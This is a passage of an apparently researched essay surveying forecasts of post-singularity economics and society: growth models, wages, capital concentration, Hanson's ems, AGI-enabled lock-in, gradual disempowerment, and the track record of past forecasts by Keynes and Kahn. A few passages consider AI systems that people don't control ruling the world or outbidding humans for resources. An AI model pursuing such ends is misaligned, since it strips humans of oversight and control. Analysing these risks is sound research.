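Suppose society invests 20 percent of its output, and 5 percent of the machines wear out each year. The economy then grows at a rate of $0.2A - 0.05$, where $A$ is the yearly output from a dollar's worth of machines. If that output is 40 cents, growth is 3 percent a year. If it is two dollars, growth is 35 percent. A single improvement in the machines raises the growth rate permanently, and continual improvement makes it rise without limit.

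Aghion and colleagues call this a Type I explosion. In a Type II explosion, income becomes infinite at a finite date, which is the mathematical sense of a singularity. They show that this can happen if machines also do all the research. If the elasticity is exactly 1, it can happen even when machines do only half the tasks in production and half in research, provided that new ideas raise output strongly enough. (Their proof of this contained a mistake, which Trammell found and corrected.)

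They doubt that the conditions for an explosion will hold. Good ideas may get harder to find, and AI might be a better fisherman, but "it would not change what is in the pond". The laws of nature may also limit some essential inputs. Economic growth did not speed up as computers became about a hundred billion times faster after the Second World War, while power stations have improved only modestly and face thermodynamic limits.

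Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, take explosive growth more seriously, defining it as growth about ten times faster than today's, an acceleration like that of the Industrial Revolution. One of their reasons is increasing returns. Doubling the workers and machines would double output, because you could build a second copy of every factory. But you would also have twice as many researchers, whose ideas every factory can use, so output would more than double. A richer economy today doesn't automatically produce more people, but a richer economy of AI workers could keep adding more of them. They considered nine counterarguments, including regulation and production bottlenecks, and concluded that none decisively rules out explosive growth, though they also wrote that nobody should be highly confident it will happen.

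Jones and Tonetti tried to predict dates, starting with an estimate of how much past growth came from moving tasks from people to machines. They calculate that if American businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, at least 87 percent of productivity growth up to 2023 would have been lost, or 57 percent under a more cautious assumption about the elasticity. They asked ChatGPT which tasks firms had automated, a step they call "heroic". In a February talk, they attributed around half of past economic growth to automation, according to Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026). They caution in their March draft that the numbers may change.

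They then simulated the future, with three assumptions about the last few tasks:

| Can machines do every task? | Growth in the long run | Capital's share of income |
|---|---|---|
| No, people always do 3 percent of tasks | Falls to about the rate at which people improve | Falls towards zero |
| Almost, with the human share shrinking towards zero | Keeps rising | Stays at about 36% |
| Yes, by a definite date | Explodes | Rises to 100% |

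If machines everywhere improve at the pace they have set in American business since 1950, growth reaches only 2.5 percent a year by 2075. For the next 75 years the three futures look the same, so nobody could tell from growth statistics which one the economy was heading for. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth passes 6 percent by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040. Income then becomes infinite by about 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people.

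Jones (2026), in *AI and Our Economic Future*, makes the case less technically. American growth has stayed near 2 percent a year for 150 years, and Jones thinks it distinctly possible that automating intelligence will speed it up. But people now have 100 million times more transistors on their desks than in the 1970s without being 100 million times more productive. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) agrees that faster growth will be slow to arrive.

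Critics mostly accept the equations but dispute the inputs. In *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), the blogger Bayesian Investor expects growth of at least 30 percent by 2040, while the fastest scenario the blogger had seen from Jones reached 13 percent. The blogger thinks automation will come earlier than Jones allows. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) traces most of the disagreement to how seriously each side takes bottlenecks. Coey (2025) had earlier pointed out that if AI made medicine and entertainment nearly free, living standards might improve enormously while total growth stayed low, because so much spending would have moved to whatever was still scarce.

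The models give fairly similar conditions for an explosion, but their estimates of when those conditions will be met differ by decades. The date depends on how fast engineers can automate the hardest tasks, and economists have no special knowledge of that.

### What happens to wages

The housing example also shows why wages might rise for years and then collapse. Suppose people do the construction and machines do the design. In a competitive market, a builder earns what one more unit of construction adds to output. At first that is 0.5. It rises to 1.65 when design improves tenfold and approaches 2 as design becomes unlimited, so automating design nearly quadruples the builder's wage. Then a company starts selling robots that do a unit of construction for 0.1. Builders can't charge more than that, so their wage falls to a fifth of where it started, even though the economy is much richer.

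Korinek and Suh (2024) derive this path from a complete model in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*. They rank tasks by complexity and assume that machines take them over in order, starting with the simplest. If there is a most complex task, machines can do all the work by some finite date, and wages collapse as that date approaches, however much people save. If complexity has no upper limit, some human work always remains and wages may keep growing. Korinek (2024) adds in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* that even without an upper limit, wages can fall if automation moves too fast.

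Korinek and Suh consider two scenarios for artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do any human task. Full automation is 20 years away in one and 5 years away in the other. They took those dates from the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton, who guessed in May 2023 that it would take between 5 and 20 years. Their model shows what happens to wages on the way to full automation, but it doesn't predict when full automation will arrive.

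One common argument that people will keep working relies on comparative advantage, the principle that people can gain from trade even with a partner who is better at everything. A lawyer who types faster than her secretary is still better off spending her time on legal work. In the same way, people might keep working as long as machine time is scarce. The principle explains why people would have something to do, but it does not guarantee any particular wage. A secretary's pay depends on what it would cost to get the typing done another way, and if a machine can do it for a few cents an hour, the secretary may not earn enough to buy food.

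Korinek and Suh found that slowing automation could significantly benefit workers while causing a growing loss of output. In *Income and inequality under asymptotically full automation*, Bond and Kremens (2023) prefer a tax-funded basic income.

### Who owns the machines?

If wages stop mattering, income depends on what people own. The economist Thomas Piketty argued in 2013 that wealth tends to concentrate without limit because the rich save more and earn better returns. Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past, because capital needed workers to use it. A third hammer is little use to a person with two hands, so when the rich accumulated capital, they drove down its returns and pushed up wages. Once robots can swing the hammers, extra capital stays useful without more workers, so accumulating it no longer has these effects.

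Economists measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everybody has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. According to Trammell and Patel, the coefficient in America is 0.42 for income, 0.75 for wealth, and over 0.9 for shares in public companies. If all income came from capital and everyone held the same mix of assets, the coefficient for income would rise to about 0.75. The highest national figure on record for income is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. Trammell and Patel expect the coefficient to rise even higher than 0.75, because poorer households hold much of their wealth in ordinary houses, which contribute nothing to an automated economy. About a quarter of Americans have no net wealth.

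Differences in saving would then widen the gap, and faster growth would widen it more quickly. Suppose two families start with equal fortunes, and one reinvests all its returns while the other spends half. After thirty years, the first family is about twice as rich as the second if capital earns 5 percent a year, and nearly fourteen times as rich if it earns 20 percent. Trammell and Patel conclude that almost everything would eventually belong to whichever heirs of the richest people at the transition saved most and took the right amount of risk.

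They expect much the same to happen between countries. Poor countries have been catching up by bringing modern equipment to underused workers. Bringing in equipment would no longer help them much if it did not need workers. Owning oil or minerals would not make up for this, because natural resources earn only about 5 percent of the world's income.

All of this requires full automation. In Jones and Tonetti's simulation, capital's share would fall towards zero if people always did 3 percent of the tasks. The owners would have vast numbers of machines whose products were almost worthless, and most spending would go to the people who did the remaining work. Jones and Tonetti suggest that for some decades this work might include running a kindergarten class, helping a confused patient through the night, and playing professional sport. People might not buy tickets to watch a robot play tennis,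 even if it played excellently. Whether people would pay for human work that machines could do depends on their tastes, which growth theory does not predict.

Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, disputes the claims that labour's share of income will go to zero and that only a worldwide progressive tax on capital could then contain inequality. He kept losing track of the argument because it combined many separate questions, including how fast equipment wears out and who really pays a tax. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dos Capital*, complains that people who make economic arguments about AI often leave their key assumptions unstated and sometimes don't notice them.

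Extreme inequality also need not mean poverty. If output rose a hundredfold and the owners of capital gave everyone else 1 percent of it, everyone else would together receive as much as the whole world produces today. But a person with no capital and no labour she could sell would get a share only if someone chose to give it to her or a government required it.

### The Age of Em

Robin Hanson's book *The Age of Em* (2016) is the fullest attempt to apply standard social science to the world after a singularity. Hanson assumes that cheap ems, which are software emulations of particular people's brains, arrive before any other AI as capable as people. He then asks what would happen if nobody made a special effort to prevent it. In a passage quoted by Econlib, he explains that he considered what to expect before what to hope for or fear because it is hard to steer the future without knowing where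 it would otherwise go.

By choosing ems, Hanson partly avoids Yudkowsky's objection that social regularities will disappear when their human causes do. An em has a human mind, so human psychology still applies. Hanson could then work out the effects of what software changes, such as how easily a mind can be copied and how fast it runs.

Wages are the clearest case of what economics can predict. A company that needs a thousand programmers can find one superb programmer and make a thousand ems, or software emulations, of her brain. Since anyone can make more workers this way, competition pushes an em's wage down to about the cost of the hardware it runs on. Biological humans cannot compete at that wage, but Hanson thought they might live well as retirees because they would start out owning everything.

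He also predicted that the economy would double every month. One of his arguments starts from 3D printers that can make about half of their own parts in three days. If the other half took ten times longer, a printer could copy itself in about five weeks. His other argument starts from how much growth accelerated when farming replaced foraging and when industry replaced farming. Another jump of similar size would give a doubling time of between a week and a month. Monthly doubling multiplies output by 4,096 in a year. If energy use grew as fast, after about 13 months it would equal all the sunlight reaching the Earth.

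Some forecasts are much more detailed. Mental fatigue lowers people's performance by about 0.1 percent a minute, so Hanson expected many em tasks to last about an hour. He claimed his analysis would usefully inform at least 30 percent of future situations if his assumptions held, and at least 10 percent whether or not they did. Scott Alexander quotes those numbers in Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016). He liked the book but found it strange that anyone would try to predict the future in such detail, including two pages on future swear words.

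Bryan Caplan, an economist and a colleague of Hanson's, criticized the growth forecast in Econlib (2016). He said that hundreds of bottlenecks would slow growth, and that even zoning could be enough to prevent the forecast from coming true. If ems were bad at any crucial task, slow biological humans would have to do it. Hanson answered that the same reasoning would have ruled out the jumps to farming and industry. In a second Econlib exchange (2016), Caplan replied that monthly doubling would require overcoming an accelerating series of bottlenecks. He thought a one-in-a-million chance was generous for the forecast even if ems arrived, and accused Hanson of applying growth theory to a situation "the model was never designed to handle".

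Hanson's history shows that bottlenecks can be overcome, but two past jumps are a very small sample for predicting the size of a third. Caplan's estimate of one in a million also seems hard to defend. The $AK$ model already allows monthly doubling if machines can copy themselves within weeks and do every job involved. It is uncertain whether engineers could build such machines, and neither man had much evidence about it.

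Caplan's other main objection was that employers would copy the most docile workaholics and treat them as slaves, which would make at least 90 percent of Hanson's details wrong. Hanson had asked critics to rank him against tenured social scientists doing the same job with simple standard theories, a test he describes in Overcoming Bias' *My Questions For Bryan*. In Econlib (2016), Caplan put him at the 20th percentile for accuracy and said that no standard theory predicts which people would be emulated.

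Alexander thought that companies would go further and alter the ems until they were hardly human. In Overcoming Bias' *Alexander on Age of Em*, Hanson replied that rest, friendship and wandering thoughts help people do good work, so employers would have reason to keep them. That may be true of the first ems, but it becomes less convincing as engineers learn which parts of a mind they can remove. Hanson offered no assurances about the long term.

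Other critics rejected the method itself. Hanson complains in *Social Science Critics*, on Overcoming Bias, that many people accept forecasts based on physics or computer science but not on social science. One reviewer he cites thought social science applies only to biological creatures. A critique in Washington Monthly questions his assumption that competition will select efficient institutions, since imitation and politics also shape real markets. It recommends looking for the forces that limit the range of possible futures.

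The writer Calum Chace disputed the premise. According to Overcoming Bias' *Chace on Age of Em*, he thought Hanson was dogmatic to insist that AI would produce little of interest before brain emulation. Chace has turned out to be right, since language models now write a large amount of software and nobody has emulated a human brain.

Some of the book's forecasts could hold even if its premise is false. The wage forecast requires only that workers be cheap to copy, and it agrees with Korinek and Suh's result for machines that are nothing like people. The forecast of hour-long tasks depends on human fatigue, so it has little bearing on language models. Hanson could forecast in detail largely because ems are like humans, and a forecaster who replaces them with an unfamiliar kind of mind loses most of that detail.

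### Law and government

In Hanson's scenario, humans can retire comfortably only if the ems respect their property. He thought they might, because ems would rely on the same legal and financial systems as humans, and expropriating humans could destabilize those systems. Caplan pointed out that ems would live through millennia in one human year. If each generation of ems had only a 0.5 percent chance of seizing everything, the chance per human year would be about 40 percent.

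That calculation assumes about 100 generations, or 2,500 years of em experience at 25 years each. It also assumes that the risk never falls, although a law that has lasted 99 generations may be safer than a new one. If the risk were 0.05 percent per generation, the yearly chance would be 5 percent. Nobody knows how to estimate the risk per generation, which affects the fate of the retirees far more than the growth rate does. Hanson replied that he had offered "a reasonable hope" rather than reassurance, and that he could say little about what would happen after the age of em, which might last only a year or two.

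Trammell and Patel's forecast also depends on governments, because their dynasties keep their fortunes only if governments protect inherited wealth and don't tax most of it away. They think a democracy could redistribute more easily after full automation, because it would no longer need to reward people for working hard. But ordinary people might not keep enough political influence to demand redistribution. A single country would still have trouble taxing capital. If investors earn 5 percent a year and send all new investment to a country with lower taxes, they will have twice as much capital there as in the higher-tax country after about a decade. If they earn 100 percent a year, this happens within a year.

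Growth models usually leave out war and the collapse of governments, and bottlenecks make that omission more serious. Jones (2026) warns in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that weak links slow the benefits of AI but may speed up the risks, because damaging one link can do great harm. His example is someone using a powerful AI to hack the financial system. In the housing example, doing ten times as much of one task raises output from 1 to 1.8, but doing a tenth as much cuts it to 0.18. Even unlimited design would then raise output only to 0.2.

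## Could the distant future be easier to predict than the transition?

Hanson's retirees keep their comfort only as long as the laws that protect them last. If laws and governments keep changing after the singularity, a forecast for the year 3000 should be much less reliable than one for 2100. But some writers expect the changes to stop, which might make the distant future easier to predict than the transition. Bostrom (2009), in *The Future of Humanity*, gives the example of a traveller whose position may be hard to predict one hour into her journey, but who will predictably have arrived after five hours.

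We can predict where a traveller will end up if we know her destination. Bostrom thought that technology might also have a destination. According to his Technological Completion Conjecture, if research never effectively stops, it will eventually produce every important basic capability that any possible technology could provide. For example, if a cure for ageing is possible, a funding cut in 2030 might delay it but would not prevent it. The conjecture would be false if some possible technology is too hard to develop even with unlimited time, or if nobody ever bothers to develop it. It also doesn't cover what anyone will do with these capabilities.

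Bostrom, discussing cyclical theories of history, mentions a more general reason why things might settle down. Any closed system with a finite number of states must eventually stay in one state forever or start repeating itself. But we can't use this to predict when either will happen. A row of 300 switches has more possible settings than the observable universe has atoms, so it could change every second for far longer than the age of the universe without repeating a setting.

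### Tracks

In his 1998 comment on Vinge, Bostrom suggested that the values of a few people might determine where history ends up. He argued that if the creators of a superintelligence make no serious mistake, it will share their values. He expected it to keep its most basic values and to have good enough technology to make the world fit them. Each value has an end state, the arrangement of matter that best satisfies it. Only a fairly small number of values are likely to be common among the most influential people when the first superintelligence arrives, so there are only a few plausible end states. Bostrom called the routes to these end states tracks. His track hypothesis is that once events are on a track, they will inevitably reach its end.

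Bostrom's argument turns a question about superhuman minds into one about the people who build them. A superintelligence could want to turn the universe into park benches, but Bostrom found it hard to imagine why anybody would build one that did. A forecaster would therefore study the people likely to build it, but would first have to identify them. Nobody in 1998 could have named OpenAI, which was founded in 2015. The list of values may also be longer than Bostrom hoped. If the possible builders disagree on ten yes-or-no questions, such as whether the happiness of animals counts, there are up to 1,024 possible combinations of answers.

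Bostrom warned that even a forecaster who knew which value would win out might not know much about the resulting world. If that value were creating as much pleasure as possible, it might be very difficult to calculate whether one enormous mind or trillions of tiny ones would produce more.

His later essay, *The Future of Humanity*, makes a similar point about the spread into space that he had forecast in 1998. The process might be simple to predict from outside, but the lives inside it, if there are any, would depend on how it started.

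### How to store a value for a million years

The track hypothesis requires values to stay fixed for a very long time, which has never happened. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023) argue in *AGI and Lock-in* that AGI could make this possible by running institutions that pursue almost any chosen goal for millions of years, and plausibly trillions. They claim only that this is feasible, and say little about how likely anyone is to do it.

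Suppose the major powers agree to ban weapons that could destroy civilisation, and want the ban to last. They would first have to record what they mean by it. A written treaty is a poor record because its drafters won't be around to say whether it covers weapons invented later. An AGI could discuss thousands of difficult cases with the drafters and then be stored so that it can judge new ones. If scientists learn to emulate human brains, the drafters could also store emulations of themselves.

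The next step is to copy that mind without mistakes. Computers can do this by keeping several copies of each bit and going with the majority. If each copy has an independent chance $p$ of being wrong when the computer checks it, the majority of three copies is wrong with probability

$$3p^2(1-p) + p^3$$

For $p$ = 1 percent, this is about 1 in 3,400, and with nine copies it is about 1 in 80 million. An earthquake could destroy every copy in one building, so the powers would also keep copies on different continents.

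An AGI has to learn about the world to do its work, and what it learns might change its goals, even if its original version is stored perfectly. To check, the institution could regularly restart that version and ask it to judge what its more experienced successors are doing. The institution could also give several copies the same evidence in different orders and see whether they reach the same verdict. If an argument kept changing their minds, a very cautious institution could forbid them to consider it, and might even stop all progress in philosophy.

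Finally, somebody has to enforce the ban. Human soldiers and police can refuse orders or join a coup, but an institution with reliable AGI could replace them with machines that share its goals. If it were already far stronger than everyone else, it would mainly have to stop others from building weapons of mass destruction, raising a rival force, or escaping into space to do either.

Finnveden and colleagues think the arguments about storage and enforcement are solid, but they are less sure that engineers can give an AGI the intended goals and keep those goals from drifting, which nobody had solved when they wrote. They point out that a dominant institution could use slow and expensive methods, because it could ban any competitor that used faster ones. It also wouldn't need AI more capable than roughly human-level AGI.

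### What a small yearly risk adds up to

If an order has the same chance $h$ of ending each year, its chance of lasting $t$ years is $(1-h)^t$. Its half-life, the time by which it has an even chance of having ended, is

$$t_{1/2} = \frac{\ln 2}{-\ln(1-h)}$$

| Chance of ending each year | Half-life | Chance of lasting 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 69 years | 0.004% |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 690 years | 37% |
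| 1 in 10,000 | about 6,900 years | 90% |
| 1 in a million | about 690,000 years | 99.9% |

Finnveden and colleagues cite an estimate that the chance of a natural existential catastrophe this century is around 1 in 10,000. That is about one in a million a year, a risk that would sound far too low for a government. They expect an AI civilisation to be even safer from natural disasters, because machines with nuclear power could survive an asteroid impact that blocked sunlight.

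Other people have always been a bigger danger to governments. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted 12 years because other countries defeated it. Removing one danger may not help much. Finnveden and colleagues mention an analysis by the researcher Anders Sandberg, which found that the average dictator would stay in power only about four years longer if people did not age. Generals or invaders could still overthrow a dictator who did not age, so an institution would have to deal with several dangers at once to achieve lock-in.

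Nobody knows what the yearly risk would be, and averaging the possible risks underestimates the chance that an order lasts. Suppose a forecaster thinks the risk is equally likely to be 1 percent or one in a million. The order then has about a 50 percent chance of lasting a thousand years, because it would almost certainly survive at the lower risk and almost certainly fail at the higher one. Using the average risk, about 0.5 percent a year, would put that chance below 1 percent. If the order survives its first century, the chance that it has the lower risk rises from 50 percent to about 73 percent.

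A government's risk of losing power could also fall over time. *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay by the philosopher William MacAskill for Forethought, describes a government that secures itself for ten years, uses them to secure the next twenty, then the next forty, and so on, which he calls "lock-in escape velocity". Suppose the government has a 10 percent chance of losing power in the first stage, and that this chance halves with each later stage. It would then have about an 81 percent chance of lasting forever. If the risk stayed at 10 percent a stage, it would have only a 35 percent chance of surviving ten stages, or about 10,000 years, and would be certain to fall eventually.

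### Four end states

Suppose a forecaster thinks that four arrangements of the world are equally likely in 2100:

- a federation that enforces one constitution everywhere
- a single dominant country
- several powers that can never conquer each other
- rule by AI systems that people don't control

She also thinks each of them would have a one-in-a-million chance of ending in any given year. If she is alive in 2100 and sees that the federation has won, she can predict with 99.9 percent confidence that it will still exist in 3100.

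Today, however, she has to give the federation about a 25 percent chance for both 2100 and 3100, and her uncertainty is about 2 bits for each date. Persistence stops the distant future from becoming harder to predict than 2100, but it doesn't make it easier.

The distant future can be easier to predict than the transition only if different paths lead to the same outcome. Suppose the world could be in any of sixteen equally likely situations in 2060, and these lead to four possible end states by 3100, with four situations leading to each. A forecaster would then have 4 bits of uncertainty about 2060 but only 2 bits about 3100, so 3100 would be easier to predict.

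MacAskill compares history to a roulette wheel, where the ball's movement is very unpredictable during the spin, but it always settles into a single slot. Knowing that the ball will settle doesn't help predict which slot it will land in.

There is some reason to expect that the wheel will stop. If a society has some fixed chance each year of entering a very stable state, it will eventually enter one. Say the chance is 1 in 1,000 a year, and the chance of leaving again is one in a million. In the long run, the society will be in a stable state

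$$\frac{0.001}{0.001 + 0.000001} \approx 99.9\%$$

of the time. Finnveden and colleagues consider this a solid reason to expect that some features of society will stabilise. The entry chance could fall towards zero instead, but they reply that a society which had permanently made stable states very unlikely would already have stabilised something about itself.

### Early accidents with permanent results

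MacAskill argues that some effects of today's choices will last for a large part of civilisation's lifetime and will also be *path-dependent*, meaning that they could easily have been different if history had gone another way. He was answering people who think the effects of today's choices won't last, so that nothing anyone does now, except preventing extinction, can predictably affect the very distant future.

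One of his examples is the settlement of space. He estimates that minutes or hours of the Sun's total output would be enough to send small probes to every star system in the Milky Way and to other galaxies. If a star system is much easier to defend than to conquer, its first owner could keep it indefinitely, so the rule for allocating stars could determine who owns them for billions of years. They would go to whoever was most powerful when the probes left under a rule of "finders keepers", or to whoever was richest if governments auctioned them.

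This makes early choices matter more, but it makes forecasting harder. If the Technological Completion Conjecture is right, the same technology gets developed whichever path history takes, so a forecaster can predict it without predicting the path. Predicting who will own which galaxies is harder because that could depend on details as small as the wording of an auction rule.

MacAskill puts a number on how much events this century will settle. Let $V$ be how good the long-term future turns out to be, and $X$ everything that happens by 2100. The variance of $V$, which measures today's uncertainty about it, divides into two parts:

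$$\mathrm{Var}(V) = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(V \mid X)\big] + \mathrm{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[V \mid X]\big)$$

The first term on the right is the uncertainty that will remain, on average, for someone who knows what happened by 2100. The second is the uncertainty that those events will settle. MacAskill thinks this second term is about a third of the total, and that most of it comes from things other than extinction or AI disempowering humanity. He offers this as a personal judgment, without deriving it. Even if he is right, about two-thirds of the uncertainty will remain in 2100.

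### A direction without a destination

A forecaster might also predict which way society will drift without saying where it will stop. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that governments and markets serve people tolerably well largely because they need people as taxpayers, soldiers, workers and customers. As machines take over these roles, institutions will have less reason to serve people. The paper cites states that live on oil revenue, which depend less on taxes and tend to be less responsive to their citizens. This drift doesn't require an AI to seize power or a sudden jump in capability.

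They expect attempts to fix one institution to put more strain on another. For example, a government could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. People would then depend on the state for money, but the state would no longer depend on their work.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish *relative disempowerment*, in which people may be rich but have less and less influence, from *absolute disempowerment*, in which they struggle to meet basic needs. Relative disempowerment could be quite pleasant. If the economy grew by 10 percent a year while the share of spending that people control shrank by 5 percent a year, then after fifty years people would spend about nine times as much as they do now but control only 8 percent of total spending. In the absolute version, AI systems might outbid people for land and energy, and humanity could die out. Because the forecast covers both outcomes, it describes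 only the direction of change, toward less human influence. Kulveit and colleagues call this a substantial risk rather than a certainty.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, also doubts the direction. He says that scenarios of this kind include feedback that worsens the problem but omit feedback that would slow it, so in them society slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. He expects conflict and collective action to make the future branch, or even reverse. Some of this could happen before superintelligence exists, because people act on what they expect. He uses "social singularity" to mean a break in society that comes from expecting a technological singularity. A bank can fail in a similar way, when enough customers believe it will fail and withdraw their money.

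His criticism is a little unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who do discuss regulation, taxes and cultural resistance. They argue that countries that hold back will lose ground to those that don't. But their forecast then depends on how states compete, which is also in dispute. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *David Duvenaud reflects on post-AGI workshop*, the political scientist Morgan MacInnes told a meeting in July 2025 that technological competition can push states to reduce protections for their own citizens. Liam Patell of the research group GovAI responded with a model in which citizens' welfare can survive under some conditions, such as when only two states are competing. The direction of the drift could therefore depend on the number of rival states.

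Duvenaud, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, said after the meeting that it is "not a total mystery" what the main forces will be. He also said that nobody had yet proposed an especially plausible path on which human interests are respected after AGI. That may be because no such path exists, or because few people have looked for one.

### What could undo a lock-in

The argument of Finnveden and colleagues is easiest to defend if one institution dominates the world, because otherwise rivals could conquer an institution or tempt its citizens away. MacAskill replies that two countries could sign a treaty and build military AI systems that obey it, provided each could inspect the other's systems. Alternatively, defence might become so much easier than attack that borders never move. Castles and trenches gave defenders an advantage only until someone invented a better weapon, so this second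 possibility is most plausible once technological progress has ended. Alien civilisations could also be stronger rivals, though Finnveden and colleagues think we probably won't see any for billions of years.

An unexpected discovery could upset the order before progress ends, and if Popper was right, nobody can say in advance what it will be. Finnveden and colleagues answer that a dominant institution would have such a large lead that no single invention is likely to overcome it. They are less sure about hacking, which might cause worldwide damage when power is very centralised. Using identical machines adds to this risk. The majority vote among nine copies protects against errors that strike each copy separately, but one attack can corrupt all nine if they share a security flaw. If the chance of such an attack is one in a million, it is 80 times as likely as the 1 in 80 million random error.

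The institution might also get a goal that nobody intended. Bostrom's track hypothesis excluded this by assuming that the creators make no serious mistake. Finnveden and colleagues say that if people fail to control AGI, the likely result is a world ruled by AI systems with the wrong goals rather than a return to ordinary human politics. Such a world might be just as stable, though they don't try to show this. A forecaster who listed possible end states by studying human values would leave it out.

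Values could also drift for good reasons. If an institution allowed free debate, its members might discover that its founders were wrong. Finnveden and colleagues raise the possibility that all institutions that take philosophy seriously enough would eventually reach much the same conclusions, whatever they started with. If such institutions also prevailed, this would be the best case for predicting that the distant future has one outcome, but nobody could describe that outcome without first doing the philosophy.

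Without that kind of convergence, the view gives a list of possible end states and a forecast that whichever one is locked in will last. Suppose the forecaster with four end states now gives lock-in a 60 percent chance of happening by 2100. She reserves a fifth of that for end states she hasn't thought of and splits the rest equally, so each of the four has a 12 percent chance. If she is right about the yearly risk of a lock-in ending, she can still be 99.9 percent sure that one would survive the following thousand years. To raise any of the four probabilities, she would have to predict who will control the first superintelligence, what they will want, and whether they will succeed in giving it the same goals.

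## How well have people forecast the social effects of past technologies?

Forecasters have tried before to predict how people would use machines that did not exist yet. Some of their forecasts are old enough for us to check whether those who predicted a technology also predicted its social effects.

### Keynes's hundred years

The economist John Maynard Keynes published his best-known forecast during a slump, when many people thought that the rapid progress of the nineteenth century was over. In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren*, Keynes (1930) called this "a bad attack of economic pessimism" and predicted that in a hundred years the standard of life in "progressive countries" would be between four and eight times as high.

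In 1930, Keynes predicted that living standards in "progressive countries" would be four to eight times as high by 2030, which requires growth of 1.4 to 2.1 percent a year. On the usual estimates, output per person is now four to five times its 1930 level in Britain and five to eight times in the United States. The forecast was informative because it excluded the stagnation that many of his readers expected. Keynes had assumed no important wars and no important increase in population, but growth stayed within his range despite a world war and a quadrupling of the world's population.

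Keynes did much worse on working hours. He thought that people would need some work to feel content, and that fifteen hours a week would be enough. In 1930 the average British worker worked roughly 43 hours a week, averaged over the whole year including holidays. Recent OECD figures work out to about 29 hours for Britain, 35 for the United States and 26 for Germany, which has some of the shortest hours in the world. Britain has moved about halfway to fifteen hours in nearly a century.

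Keynes was roughly right about what technology would allow. If output per person is four and a half times its 1930 level, a British worker could in principle match the average living standard of 1930 in about seven hours a week. Most people have worked longer than that, either because they preferred a higher income or because they had no real choice. Project Syndicate's *Labor's Paradise Lost* blames inequality, because the well-off have taken most of the productivity gains since the 1980s, when working hours stopped falling. That can't be the whole explanation, because many well-paid people who could afford to work less still work long hours.

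Keynes could predict income by extending a long trend that depended on thousands of separate inventions and investments, but to predict working hours he also had to know what people would want once they were richer and how much bargaining power they would have. Hours had been falling for decades when he wrote, so he had reason to expect them to keep falling, but the trend lasted only as long as people kept choosing leisure.

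### A hundred inventions by the year 2000

In 1967 Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist turned futurologist, and his colleague Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, which lists a hundred technical innovations they considered very likely by the end of the century. For *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) had a panel of eight people with scientific and industrial experience grade all the predictions.

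Muehlhauser (2016) describes the five grades in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*. They ran from "Bingo", for a remarkable prediction that had come true, down to "What?", as in "What were they thinking?" An innovation passed if its average grade was at least the second best, and about 45 of the hundred did. The panel gave some of its highest grades to cheap worldwide communication and the pervasive use of computers in business, and some of its lowest to human hibernation lasting months and the use of nuclear explosives for mining.

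Albright sorted the forecasts into nine fields. About 80 percent of those on computers and communication were correct, and no other field did better than 50 percent. He asked whether trends such as Moore's law had made computing more predictable. This is plausible, since Gordon Moore had described the trend in 1965 and Kahn and Wiener could extend it, whereas nobody had a similar trend to extend for hibernation. The result could also be luck, since an average field would contain only eleven forecasts. If every forecast independently had a 45 percent chance of being correct, there would be about a 13 percent chance that at least one of nine fields that size would get nine or more of its eleven forecasts right.

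Kahn and Wiener were also far too confident. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 percent of the estimates on the list. The wording is ambiguous, and elsewhere in the book they denied trying to predict any particular aspect of the future. But they followed the list with 25 "less likely" possibilities and gave those odds between one to five and five to one. So Muehlhauser reasons that they must have given the hundred innovations odds better than five to one, or 83 percent.

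The Brier score measures how much this overconfidence cost. It is the squared gap between the probability $f$ that a forecaster gave an event and what happened:

$$B = (f - x)^2$$

where $x$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so lower scores are better. Someone who says 50 percent every time always scores 0.25. If Kahn and Wiener gave each innovation 90 percent and 45 of them arrived, their average was

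$$0.45 \times 0.01 + 0.55 \times 0.81 = 0.45$$

which is much worse than answering "fifty-fifty" a hundred times. The exact number depends on how strictly you grade. When the futurist Andy Hines went through the same list himself, he found that 49 percent had clearly happened by 2000 and another 25 percent had come close. Even if all the near misses counted as hits, 90 percent would have been too high.

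The book also contained forecasts about society, which the panel did not grade. According to Time's *The Shape of Tomorrow*, these included a four-day working week and a median family income of $21,000 in the United States by 2000. Most full-time employees still worked five days a week that year. The actual median income was about $51,000, or roughly $10,000 in mid-1960s dollars, so if Kahn and Wiener meant the dollars of their own day, their forecast was about twice the actual figure.

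Other futurists of the time went further. Time's *The Futurists* reported a belief that by 2000 machines would produce so much that everyone in the United States would in effect be independently wealthy. One estimate was that even families without work would have an income of $30,000 to $40,000 a year in 1966 dollars. Kahn foresaw a pleasure-seeking society full of "wholesome degeneracy", and worried that Americans would have a catastrophic amount of leisure. The list of inventions had included home computers and pocket telephones, which many people who own both now use to answer work messages in the evening.

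This comparison is rougher than Albright's, because magazines tend to report the most striking forecasts and nobody on his panel graded the social ones. Still, the futurists of the 1960s made the same mistake as Keynes when they reasoned that if machines could produce more, people would work much less. The singularity scenarios that predict mass unemployment are based instead on employers no longer hiring people because machines cost less, so the earlier failures do not refute them. But those failures are a good reason to ask who would decide to stop working or hiring, and why.

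### Experts over twenty-five years

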